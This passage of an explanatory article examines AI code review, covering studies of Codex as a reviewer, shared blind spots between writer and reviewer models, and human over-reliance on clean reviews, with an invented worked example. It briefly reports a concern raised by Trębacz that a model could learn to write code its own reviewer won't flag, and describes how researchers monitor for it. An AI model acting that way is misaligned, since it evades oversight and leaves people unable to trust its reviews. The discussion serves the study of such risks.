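None of these figures isolates the effect of training. Trębacz and colleagues give no matching figure for prompted GPT-5. In OpenAI's earlier study, engineers had rated GPT-5's comments less accurate than GPT-5-Codex's. The software around the model also matters. Zhang and colleagues built a review system with a fixed way of gathering context and ran it with three combinations of models. With each combination, the system found 35% of the known problems, though not the same ones. In a simpler system that reviewed the code in a single pass, the share found varied by 15 points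 between models.

### Less thinking and model-written code

Codex's mistakes may simply be harder to spot, or the writer and reviewer may share blind spots because they are the same model. If Codex misunderstands how a library works when it writes the code, it may misunderstand it again when it reviews the code, unless it has enough tokens to look the library up. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a company that cuts the reviewer's token budget would lose the most recall on code that people are least likely to have read closely.

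In a talk, Trębacz raised the more serious risk that a model could learn to write code that its own reviewer won't flag. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing how often the reviewer usefully flags problems in Codex-written and human-written changes. They say the reviewer has remained similarly effective on both, but they have no clean way to measure the risk directly.

### Relying on a clean review

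Trębacz said people at OpenAI had already begun to rely on the reviewer, and that they might assume its approval means code is safe to deploy. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% of developers often worried that relying too much on AI would make reviews shallower. Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of merged changes that an AI had reviewed showed no human activity after the review. Some developers may have read the review carefully and found nothing to fix, so this doesn't prove carelessness.

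Over-reliance can cancel out the benefit of a critic. In this invented example, a set of code changes contains 20 serious bugs. A person working carefully catches half of them and a critic catches 40%, independently of each other:

| Invented example | Bugs caught | Bugs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Careful person without a critic | 10 | 10 |
| Critic and an equally careful person | 14 | 6 |
| Critic and a person who checks only what it reports | 8 | 12 |

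A person who fully trusts the critic misses more bugs than a person without one. Training a critic to avoid false alarms, as OpenAI did, could make this more likely, because it can lower the critic's recall, and a clean review from a critic with lower recall is weaker evidence that the code has no bugs. A prompted critic that reports only serious problems it is certain about has the same weakness.

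So far, Trębacz and colleagues have seen fewer merged changes that later need bug fixes, which suggests the AI reviewer prevents more bugs than over-reliance on it lets through. But they don't compare these changes with similar ones that had no AI review, and the models writing the code may have improved over the same period.
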